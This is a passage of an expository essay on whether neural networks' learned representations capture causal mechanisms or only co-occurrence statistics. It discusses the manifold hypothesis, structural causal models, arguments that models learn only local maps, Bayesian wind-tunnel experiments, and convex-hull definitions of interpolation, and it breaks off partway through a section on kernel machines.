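# Whether learned representations encode causal structure or only statistical proximity

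## Representation, manifold, proximity and cause: the terms of the question

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers set the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Before making a prediction, the network turns each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, and inputs that people would call similar usually get similar lists.

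Researchers disagree about whether such an arrangement amounts to knowledge of how the world works. Critics hold that it is only a record of which things tend to appear together. Defenders reply that a network must reproduce the processes behind the data if it is to predict well enough over varied enough data. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "local", "causal" and "world model" each have several meanings.

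### How training produces a representation

A network that predicts the next word of a text receives the text as numbers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that came next, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The pattern of activations at some middle layer, often thousands of numbers, is the network's representation of that input. Nobody specifies what this pattern should look like, and the error reaches it only through the layers that come after.

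This indirect pressure has a geometric effect. If h(x) is the representation of input x and g is everything the later layers compute, then the prediction is g(h(x)). If K limits how fast the output of g can change, two predictions can differ by at most K times the distance between their representations. Inputs that require very different predictions must therefore have representations some distance apart. The inequality does not restrict the distance between representations of inputs that require the same prediction, although placing them close together is efficient because the same later weights can then serve both.

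What does a distance measure, then? For the simplest language models there is an exact answer. Word embedding models give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words turn up near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table M with one entry for every pair of words:

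M(i, j) ≈ log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

Here p(i, j) is how often words i and j share a stretch of text, and p(i) p(j) is how often they would do so by chance. Training builds the word vectors from the leading eigenvectors of the table M, which capture its dominant patterns. If the vectors have enough entries and M has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of the vectors for i and j equals M(i, j). The squared distance between the words is then M(i, i) + M(j, j) − 2M(i, j). Other things equal, words are closer the more their co-occurrence exceeds chance, so this closeness is purely statistical.

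Co-occurrence statistics can still produce surprisingly orderly representations. How often two month names co-occur depends mostly on the interval between them. From that symmetry alone, Karkada and colleagues derive that the leading coordinates of month t are the cosine and sine of 2πt/12, which trace a circle. They found the circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also inside large language models, where their proof does not strictly apply. When they deleted every month–month entry from the co-occurrence table, the months still formed a ring in the right order (this analysis left out May, which is also a verb). They attribute this to the time of year shifting the frequency of many words, so that "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. A handful of such seasonal words is enough to reconstruct the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" are not.

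So a model that learns only from associations can recover a variable that no single association contains, which means that a "merely correlational" model is not necessarily shallow.

### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a curved surface of any number of dimensions that looks flat up close. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes the manifold hypothesis as the expectation that real-world data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension.

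If a camera photographs a mug on a turntable once per degree of rotation, in greyscale at 100 by 100 pixels, each photograph is a list of 10,000 numbers, and so a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like television static. The 360 photographs lie along a closed curve, because each degree of rotation changes the pixels only slightly and a full turn leads back to the first photograph. A single number, the angle, fixes a position on the curve, however many dimensions the curve winds through. If the height of the lamp also varies, the photographs lie on a surface with two coordinates. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives images of solid objects under changing light and camera position as a standard case, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds scene composition to the factors that vary smoothly.

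A straight line between two of the photographs leaves the curve at once. The point halfway between "handle left" and "handle right" is a double exposure, not a photograph of a mug. Straight-line distance therefore differs from distance along the curve, and the difference matters in trained networks. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted one curve to its activations and another to its output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they measured the activation distances in a straight line instead, the correlations dropped to 0.89 and 0.53. For sums about people's ages, the correlation dropped from 0.999 to 0.36.

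The mug's curve also contains no information about what caused the viewing angle to change. In even light, against a plain background, a motor turning the mug and a photographer walking around it produce the same 360 pictures.

All of this is a loosely worded conjecture about data. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) states that there is no formal guarantee that the low-dimensional description has the properties mathematicians require of a manifold, and that people in machine learning often abuse the term.

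### A barometer and a storm

The standard example of association without causation is the barometer and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces it to Jeffrey in 1969. When the air pressure in a region falls far enough, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm breaks shortly afterwards. The barometer is an excellent predictor of the storm but has no effect on it.

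A structural causal model makes the difference explicit. In the definition that Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use, every variable gets its value from a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. With A for air pressure, B for the barometer reading and S for the storm:

A := N₁  B := f(A, N₂)  S := g(A, N₃)

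The functions f and g are the mechanisms. An intervention, written do(B = low), replaces the line for B with the constant "low" and leaves the other lines unchanged. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) defines it this way. Softer interventions alter a mechanism without fixing the variable's value, as replacing the barometer with a badly calibrated one would.

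An example with invented numbers shows how much seeing and doing can differ. Suppose the pressure is low one day in five. A storm follows with probability 0.7 on low-pressure days and 0.1 on other days, and the barometer reads low with probability 0.9 on low-pressure days and 0.1 on other days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.134 / 0.26, or about 0.52. Someone who tampers with the barometer to make it read low should expect a storm with probability 0.22, the same as on a random day. If someone could lower the pressure itself, the probability would be 0.7.

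Not every deliberate act counts as an intervention. If an experimenter sets the dial according to the air pressure, the dial and the storm will remain correlated, even if she acts freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests letting a randomising device set the dial, and describes the general requirement as a "surgical" change, which can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets.

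Mechanisms matter to the dispute because they stay the same when their surroundings change. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The proportions of high and low stations differ between the two countries, so the joint statistics of altitude and temperature differ too. The expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both because the physics is the same, but the expected altitude at a given temperature differs. A statistical model is a single probability distribution, while a causal model gives a distribution for each possible intervention. A full structural model can also be used to work out what would have happened in a particular past case.

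The months have the same structure as the barometer example. In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, the season raises or lowers the chance of each word separately, just as air pressure acts separately on the mercury and the storm. The embedding recovers where each word sits in the year, but it does not represent what causes what. We cannot determine from the table M whether "ski" would become rarer if newspapers removed "December" from every page.

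Of the terms in this section, "world model" varies most in meaning. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states together with a rule that assigns each input to a state. Data fit the world model if the output depends only on the state. In chess, for example, two sequences of moves that reach the same position count as the same state. This definition does not mention causes. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that successful prediction is necessary but insufficient without the mechanism that generates the data. A workable middle sense is an internal description of a domain's states and how they change, usable for more than one task.

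### Local, correlational, separate

Critics of learned representations tend to make three complaints together. The first is that the representations are local, valid only near the training data. The second is that they are correlational, recording which things occur together but not what causes what. The third is that they are separate for each domain, with no theory connecting them. Liu and colleagues move from the second complaint ("no mechanism") to the first ("bound to familiar trajectories") within a paragraph. Vafa and colleagues, whose orbit-predicting network behaved as if a different law of gravity held for each slice of the data, are closer to the third.

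Being local, being correlational and being separate are different properties, and each can occur without the others. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler fitted an ellipse to a planet's path. The ellipse is not local, because with the sun fixed at one focus, three exact sightings determine the whole curve, including the parts nobody observed. But it is correlational, because it includes no force and can't be used to predict where the planet would go if the sun lost half its mass. It is also separate, because it can't be used to describe a falling apple.

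Pressing a toaster's lever closes a circuit, and the current heats the wire. This rule is causal and correctly predicts what happens when someone cuts the cord, but it covers only toasters. Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to the load, is also causal, and it holds for beams and guitar strings as well. It is local, because it fails once the load is heavy enough to deform the metal permanently. Other regularities join distant domains with no apparent cause. The second most common word in a language appears roughly half as often as the most common, and in many countries the second-largest city has roughly half the population of the largest.

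Evidence against one complaint therefore does not refute the others. A network that predicts well far from its training data may still, like Kepler's laws, describe the pattern without the mechanism that produces it. A link between mechanism and reach is plausible, since a rule that holds when other parts of the system change should also hold further from the training data, but Liu and colleagues offer it as speculation. The link does not follow from the definitions and has to be tested.

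### Two meanings of "local"

Physicists also call their laws local, and mean something else. Newton's account of an orbit needs only the planet's present position and the one just before. For a short time step Δ,

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ² a(r(t))

where r is position and a(r) is the acceleration that gravity produces at that place. Liu and colleagues call this temporal locality. The rule ignores all earlier history, yet it holds at any distance from the sun, near the training data or far from it. Fitting an ellipse works the other way round, drawing on a long stretch of the past. A lookup table that pairs every two consecutive positions in the training set with the position that followed would be local in both senses, and hopeless for a new planet. That physical laws are local is therefore no defence of a model that is local in input space.

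A third, minor usage appears in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024), where the "local" manifold hypothesis is the claim that one given dataset lies near a manifold.

### What a representation contains and what the model does with it

Suppose a network forecasts storms, and a researcher trains a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity off the network's activations. If the probe recovers the air pressure, that information is present in the activations, but the forecast may still depend on something else encoded there, such as the barometer reading. Vafa and colleagues point out more generally that when a probe can extract several descriptions of the state, it cannot show which one the model uses.

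Editing a network's activations can show whether its output depends on the shape of its representations. Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's internal state from one weekday to another along a curve fitted to its weekday activations, and the output probability passed through the days in between in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the research company Goodfire, reports a similar test on a network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley from the current state and a random push to the left or right. The network's encodings of the car's position form a curve, and moving along it moved the car smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted frames, while straight-line edits produced garbled frames.

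Researchers describe such results as showing that the geometry plays a causal role, which can be misread as a claim about causes in the world. The edits are interventions on the network, so they establish that the ring of weekdays is a cause of the network's answer, even though Monday does not cause Tuesday. Similarly, editing the storm forecaster's internal record of the barometer could change its forecast, even though barometers do not cause storms.

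## The argument that models learn local maps and no general theory

Several writers have combined the complaints of locality, correlation and separateness into one argument. They argue that training gives a neural network maps of the regions its data cover but cannot produce a theory that reaches beyond them. They disagree about why, and in places contradict each other.

### Four versions

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, gave a geometric version of the argument in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He describes a network's layers as a chain of simple continuous transformations that together form a very complicated one, and compares the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper one small movement at a time. The method works only if training can find a continuous map from inputs to outputs and the training examples sample that map densely. He writes that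 a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the settings that land a rocket on the moon, while engineers with a physical theory need one or a few. He calls what the network does "local generalization" and what the engineers do "extreme generalization".

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks a language model does something close to exact Bayesian inference, reweighting a set of possible explanations for the text so far as each new word arrives. Training fixes that set. As gentic.news relays his thesis, models work well inside the map they have learned, while discovery requires a new map. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) imagines a model trained on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. He predicts that it will refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results, but "will never derive Einstein's relativity",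 because it cannot reject absolute time and propose spacetime.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind also uses Einstein as his test case in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), later published at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy accepts that language models can do induction and, increasingly, deduction, but says they are structurally incapable of abduction. He argues that learning from prediction errors could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory made almost no errors.

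Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), contrast data-based prediction with theory-based causal reasoning, using heavier-than-air flight as their example. In the late nineteenth century the available evidence, including a long record of failures, suggested that people would not fly. The Wright brothers believed otherwise, broke the problem into parts and ran experiments that produced new data. A model that reflects the balance of existing evidence would have predicted that they would fail. This argument is strong against a model trained once on a fixed collection of text, but weaker against a system that chooses its own experiments and learns from the results, because it can also produce new data.

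### The premises

Put together, the four versions rest on five premises:

1. A network computes a continuous map, so it is reliable only where training examples lie close together. Experiments on interpolation and extrapolation bear on this.
2. Training for prediction rewards any regularity that predicts, whether or not it reflects a cause, so a network can succeed without representing mechanisms. The relevant evidence includes theorems about what observations and interventions reveal, theorems about agents that cope with change, tests under distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use), and studies of networks trained on planetary orbits and board games.
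3. Training fixes the set of explanations that a network can consider. Researchers can look for those explanations inside trained networks and can test whether language models come up with new ones.
4. A theory that joins separate domains lies outside that set. Studies of whether one internal representation serves several domains bear on this.
5. Where the old theory already predicts well, prediction error cannot lead to a better one. Attempts at scientific discovery by language models, including models trained only on old texts, bear on this.

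Chollet relies mainly on the first premise, Felin and Holweg on the second, Misra on the third and fourth, and Zahavy on the fifth. One premise can be false without the others being false. If networks turn out to extrapolate well, Chollet's version of the argument fails but Zahavy's is unaffected, because a network could apply Newton's laws to every planet in the galaxy without ever developing the idea of curved spacetime.

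### Continuity and dense sampling

Suppose a learner knows only that a function's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To guarantee an error below ε at a given point, the learner needs an example within ε/L of that point. Covering a d-dimensional region with sides of length 1 takes on the order of (L/ε)^d examples. With L/ε = 10, a function of one variable needs about ten examples and a function of six variables about a million. Chollet's figure for the rocket is therefore reasonable for a learner that knows only that the function is smooth. An engineer who knows the form of the law needs only a few measurements, just as three sightings fix Kepler's ellipse.

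But a general theory can be continuous too. Newton's rule for a planet's next position is continuous, except at collisions, and using it doesn't require a dense sample of the solar system. Continuity implies a need for dense sampling only if the network's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to choose when several fit the data, amounts to little more than smoothness. Whether it does is an empirical question. The value of d is also an empirical question: it is the number of pixels in the worst case, and the much smaller dimension of the data manifold if the manifold hypothesis is right. Chollet later recast his claim as one about interpolation along such a manifold.

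A language model in use also does more than compute one continuous map. After each pass through the network, a program picks one word from the resulting probabilities and appends it to the input. This choice is discrete, and every later pass depends on it. Over many passes, the system can carry out multi-step procedures.

Chollet's most specific prediction was that no amount of data would let a deep learning model read a product manager's description of some software and write the code. Language models now do this routinely, which is strong evidence against his claim that reasoning and programming are out of reach for such models "no matter how much data you throw at them". It is weaker evidence against the claim that they need dense sampling, since the models that do this were trained on enormous amounts of code.

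### The wind tunnels

Nobody can check whether a language model assigns the right probabilities to the next word of a newspaper article, because the correct probabilities are unknown. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) avoids this problem by using artificial tasks, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", for which the correct probabilities can be calculated.

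Each task has a hidden rule θ, which a program draws from a distribution π. The network reads a context c of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the rule, and must predict y for a new x. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy is

q*(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ,  where p(θ | c) ∝ π(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

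The ideal predictor averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighting each rule by how common it was in training and how well it fits the context. The theorem holds for any architecture, given unlimited data and capacity. The experiments test whether a real transformer, the kind of network behind language models, comes close to this ideal.

In one task, the hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. Before the k-th pair appears, k − 1 outputs are already taken and the rest are equally likely, so the correct uncertainty is log₂(21 − k) bits, which falls from 4.32 bits for the first guess to 1 bit when two outputs remain. About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings are possible, far too many to memorise. On new pairings, the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average, and that of a feedforward network of the same size was off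 by 1.85 bits. The feedforward network lacks attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier parts of its input. Different sets of probabilities can have the same uncertainty, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities themselves. For inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the probability the transformer gave to any group of outputs was off by at most 0.027 on average.

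Another task uses a process that moves at random among five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step, with different probabilities in each state. Every sequence opens with a description of these probabilities. To predict correctly, the network has to update its estimate of the hidden state at each step, shifting it according to the transition probabilities and then reweighting it by the latest symbol. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned this from sequences of 20 observations, with an error of 0.000075 bits. Its error was 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 observations and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. The error grew smoothly past the twentieth observation, so the network had probably learned a repeatable update rather than a separate answer for each position. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but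 1.79 bits at 50 observations.

The most impressive of these figures depends on tuning. Agarwal and colleagues trained another transformer of about the same size on the hidden-state task to compare architectures, and its error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times larger. The transformer's advantage over the feedforward network was also smaller on a third task, linear regression with noisy data, where its predictions diverged from the correct distribution by 0.034 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), against 0.22 for the feedforward network. Still, the evidence looks solid that small transformers can learn to weigh evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, even for new rules and for sequences somewhat longer than those in training.

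### From small transformers to large ones

Agarwal and colleagues call their result a "lower bound", meaning that transformers can do at least this much when the problem is well specified. They leave open whether large models trained on natural text work the same way, and they say their result does not cover general Bayesian model selection. Misra's claim about relativity is an upper bound, since it concerns what no language model can do. Evidence that a small network can do one thing exactly does not establish such a limit for large ones.

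The formula for the ideal predictor appears to impose a limit. If a rule never occurs in training, π(θ) is zero, and the rule keeps a weight of zero however well it fits the context. This is the most precise form of the idea that a model cannot go beyond the local map it has learned.

The theorem makes no prediction, however, when the context contradicts every rule in the training distribution. For example, a network trained only on one-to-one pairings might read a sequence in which two inputs share an output. Every rule then has a weight of zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Training placed no constraint on the network's answer in this case, so the answer may be sensible or nonsense, depending on the network's inductive bias.

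A language model gives a positive probability to every text that its vocabulary can spell, including Einstein's papers, because its last layer computes probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive. The probability of Einstein's papers is tiny, but so is the probability of any particular long text. The important question is how much a suitable context could raise the papers' probability.

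The experimenters chose the rules in the wind tunnels, but nobody knows what plays the role of θ for a model trained on a large part of the written record. It might be topics and writing styles, or it might include procedures for proposing and testing hypotheses, because the record contains many people doing that. A fixed set of possibilities can also be vast. The set of all programs shorter than a few thousand characters is fixed, and some of those programs solve the equations of general relativity.

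A later experiment from Misra's group, reported in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), partly tests these questions. A program chose between two kinds of rule, and the network had to infer both the kind and the rule itself. The rule was either an arbitrary one-to-one pairing of 16 symbols or a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, two examples that fit a rotation raise its probability to 0.938, and three raise it to 0.995, because an arbitrary pairing would rarely fit by chance. When the symbols were the integers 0 to 15, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct uncertainty.

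Then Dalal and colleagues shuffled the meanings of the symbols for every sequence and supplied the key at the start. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters did little better, at 1.17 bits. Separately, a network learned to read the key with perfect accuracy, but when it had to read the key and then add, its accuracy was 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The 2.8-million-parameter network also failed to recognise rules of the form ax + b, with an error of 1.11 bits, and enlarging it to 25 million parameters did not help. It easily handled pairings that undo themselves, so that f(f(x)) = x, with an error of 0.009 bits even with shuffled symbols.

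Both kinds of rule were in the training data each time, so this tests whether a model can choose between hypotheses, not whether it can invent one. The failures still don't fit the map argument well, because the network did not learn rules of the form ax + b even though they generated half of the training sequences in that experiment. The obstacle was what gradient descent could find within the range the training data covered, not the limit of that range. The obstacle may not be permanent, as Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning of rotations.

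The experimenters also gave the self-undoing pairings to five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any special training. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated, as they should, but their uncertainty was not "near-exact". It was off by 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for the small transformer trained on the task. The measurements are rough, since the experimenters had only the five highest probabilities for some models and only 20 sampled answers for others, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, this is the most direct test of large models against a computable answer that the group has reported in these papers.

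### Shannon, Kolmogorov and the digits of pi

Misra has also described his limit using two measures of information, Shannon's and Kolmogorov's, with the digits of pi as his example. Columbia University's *Talks & Media* page lists two of his essays from March 2026, *The Wall Between Shannon and Kolmogorov* and *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops.*

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures the average unpredictability of a source. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints a string x. In the known digits of pi, each digit appears about a tenth of the time, and counting which digits follow which doesn't help predict the next one. A predictor that learned only such statistics would need log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, per digit, and so about 3.3 million bits for the first million digits. A program of a few hundred characters can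 print them all. In Misra's view, a language model is like this predictor because it learns the statistics but doesn't find the program, which is what a scientist does.

The trouble is that entropy belongs to a source and complexity to a string, and this comparison uses two different sources. The figure of 3.32 bits is the entropy of a source that draws digits at random, for which the digits of pi would be an astonishing output. A source that always prints pi has an entropy of zero. When both measures refer to the same source they nearly agree. If a program can compute the source's probabilities P, then

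H(P) ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities and c depends only on the programming language. For a given source, expected complexity is entropy plus at most a constant, apart from the few bits it takes to state how long the output should be. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat the two theories as having a common purpose in some respects and fundamental differences in others. There is a similar result for single outputs, Brudno's theorem, which Cosma Shalizi describes in the notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory*. For almost every output of an ergodic process (one whose long-run averages come out the same in nearly every run), complexity grows at the same rate as entropy.

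A trained network is itself a program, too. Anyone who has the weights can use the network's predictions to compress a text, spending few bits on words that the network made likely and many on words that it made unlikely. The compressed text, together with the network, is a complete description of the original, and so

K(text) ≤ size of the network + total prediction loss in bits + c

Lowering the loss of a fixed-size network therefore lowers an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. Training on Shannon's measure is already a search for compact programs, but only among those the network can express.

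The remaining difference between ordinary text and the digits of pi is how easily gradient descent can find the rules behind them. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, each of which has to reduce the loss. This works for text because even a partly correct account of grammar improves prediction. But a program for pi with one wrong term in its series soon prints digits that match no better than chance. The loss therefore stays near 3.32 bits per digit until the program is almost entirely correct, which leaves gradient descent no small improvements to build on. Mathematicians derived their formulas for pi from the geometry of the circle rather than from its digits. A language model trained on mathematical text can likewise write a program for pi without inferring it from the digits.

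Training sometimes recovers from flat stretches of this kind. Without the gradual schedule, the rotation network of Dalal and colleagues made no progress on rotations for 80,000 training steps and then learned them suddenly. It is hard to predict which problems will behave like rotations and which like ax + b.

Unlike entropy, Kolmogorov's theory can also divide the description of a single string into meaningful regularities and accidental detail, as Grünwald and Vitányi discuss. The first part comes close to what critics mean by a theory. But no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so human scientists fall short of this ideal too.

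### Relativity without an error signal

Zahavy's premise about general relativity is the same search problem with a historical example. If a network with weights w predicts f(x) where the observation is y, the gradient of its squared error is

2 (f(x) − y) ∂f/∂w

When the prediction is almost right, the first factor is almost zero, and so is the adjustment. Zahavy notes that experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The only known failure of Newton's theory was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. The unexplained turning is about 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds in that time, so the discrepancy is about one part in 12.5 million.

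The strength of that signal depends on the loss. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit well enough to be confident that the discrepancy was real, so a loss that divides each error by its measurement uncertainty, as is common in statistics, would have made it stand out. A language model also trains on physicists' writing rather than on planetary positions, and physicists wrote a good deal about the conflict between forces that act instantly at a distance and fields that spread through space. Zahavy concedes that an AI system could plausibly spot such a contradiction. He argues that choosing the axioms that repair it is a separate task, which Einstein managed in 1907 by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity.

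One reply is that Einstein was also compressing, because he brought inertia and gravitation under one law. Zahavy answers that a machine built to compress might instead patch Newton's theory by adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan, because curved geometry makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. That is a fair objection to any search that accepts only immediate improvements, but compression can still be a standard for judging theories once someone has proposed them. Vulcan needs a mass and an orbit chosen to fit the observations, whereas general relativity predicts the extra precession of Mercury's orbit with no adjustable parameters.

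The claim that language models cannot perform abduction at all looks too strong, partly because of an example Zahavy uses. He says the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, require an abductive leap. "Claude Opus 5" (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for the language model of that name on the first version of the benchmark. Zahavy adds that the puzzles leave out physical simulation, which he considers the key to Einstein's thought experiments. That leaves his narrower claim that models lack the kind of abduction that works by imagining a physical situation and changing it. He thinks models that generate an environment and respond to a user's actions could eventually supply it. In his view, models that only generate video show apples falling because apples usually fall in their training data.

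Behind this dispute is an older one about whether scientists derive theories from data. Brett Hall devotes much of *ep 255 does this research explain how llms work*, a podcast episode on the wind tunnel papers, to induction, Bayesianism and critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view that scientists guess at theories and try to refute them rather than extracting them from data. If Popper was right, no gradient ever led to any theory, including Newton's. The lack of an error signal would then be normal in science, and could not by itself explain why people can form general theories and machines cannot.

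The 1915 cutoff in Misra's version of the Einstein test is too late. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905, in special relativity, so the training data would include that step. It would also include the draft theory he published with Marcel Grossmann in 1913, which contained the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and came close to the final equations. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive the rest, which is nearly the opposite of Misra's "never". A cutoff before 1905 would test whether a model can abandon absolute time, and a cutoff before 1907 whether it can arrive at the equivalence principle. Such experiments are possible because researchers have begun to train language models on old texts. A success would refute Misra's prediction, but no number of failures could prove that a model with unlimited computing power would also fail.

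## Whether neural networks can go beyond interpolation

Chollet's version of the argument assumes that a network is reliable only near its training examples. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "near" means.

### The convex hull

The simplest definition of interpolation is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of them. For points on a sheet of paper, a rubber band stretched around them traces the hull's edge. Every point inside is a weighted average of the original points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction at a point inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as prediction at a point outside it. They claim that in more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the hull.

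They rely on a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that one more point falls inside the hull of the first N tends to

1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d

For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion examples. ImageNet, one of the photograph collections they examine, has about a million training images, each a list of 150,528 numbers.

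Even 11 trillion training points are far too few for their hull to contain a typical new point. A point x can lie in the hull only if some training point reaches at least as far as x in x's direction. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies beyond 99.3% of its radius, and a flat cut at that distance removes a cap holding less than 10⁻⁹⁵ of the volume. The stated threshold seems to apply to a more likely event, that at least one of the N points falls inside the hull of the others, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion.

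Interpolation in this sense remains difficult even if the manifold hypothesis is true. When Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a one-dimensional curve, the number of examples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. The mug on the turntable shows why. If its 360 photographs lay evenly around a circle, their hull would be a 360-sided polygon. Any photograph taken between two of the original angles would lie on the circle but outside the polygon, by at most 0.004% of the circle's radius.

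Defining extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data has little to do with novelty. Balestriero and colleagues similarly argue that, because successful models nearly always work outside the hull, being inside or outside it tells us little about how well a model will do. Their result refutes the claim that networks only interpolate, if "interpolate" means predicting within the hull, but it gives no evidence that networks grasp anything beyond their data.

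### Interpolation on a learned manifold

Chollet replies that networks interpolate on a manifold they have learned, not in the space of raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this and examined the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet computes just before its final decision. Using 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, they found 90% of the test images inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) likewise reports that every test image was outside the hull in a network whose last hidden layer has 64 units. It also reports that replacing test photographs from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten classes, with their nearest points in the hull reduced a network's accuracy from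 above 90% to 33%, so the part of an image that lies outside the hull can affect how it is classified.

But the activations may be the wrong space in which to test for interpolation, for the same reason as in the circle example. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained networks with 128 units in the last hidden layer to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 activations to a few numbers and reconstruct the activations from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and the more accurate classifiers needed fewer. In that smaller space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. This is compatible with the earlier result for 64 activations, because the two results concern different spaces.

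This reply makes Chollet's claim nearly untestable. When Bonnasse-Gahot let the autoencoder use 16 numbers to represent each image, only about half of the test images lay inside the hull, although the classifier had not changed. So whether a network "interpolates" depends on a setting the investigator picked. If nobody specifies the manifold beforehand, a defender can attribute every success to the input lying on it and every failure to the input lying off it.

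Bonnasse-Gahot also measures the distance from each test image to the nearest training image. The networks made more errors as this distance grew, and it predicted errors better than an image's position relative to the hull did. He takes this as support for "local generalization". It is some support, but a badly scrawled 4 that resembles a 9 lies far from clear examples of either digit, and even an ideal classifier would misclassify it more often. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so none was far away in the sense that matters to the dispute. The claim is much easier to test when the problem defines the distance, as when a network is trained on numbers up to 1 and tested on 3.

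### Kernel machines

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has a more general argument for locality. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with every training example xᵢ:

y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The kernel K measures similarity, and aᵢ determines how much example i counts. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, shows that training puts any network into roughly this form. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the prediction at x changes at the rate

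dy(x)/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

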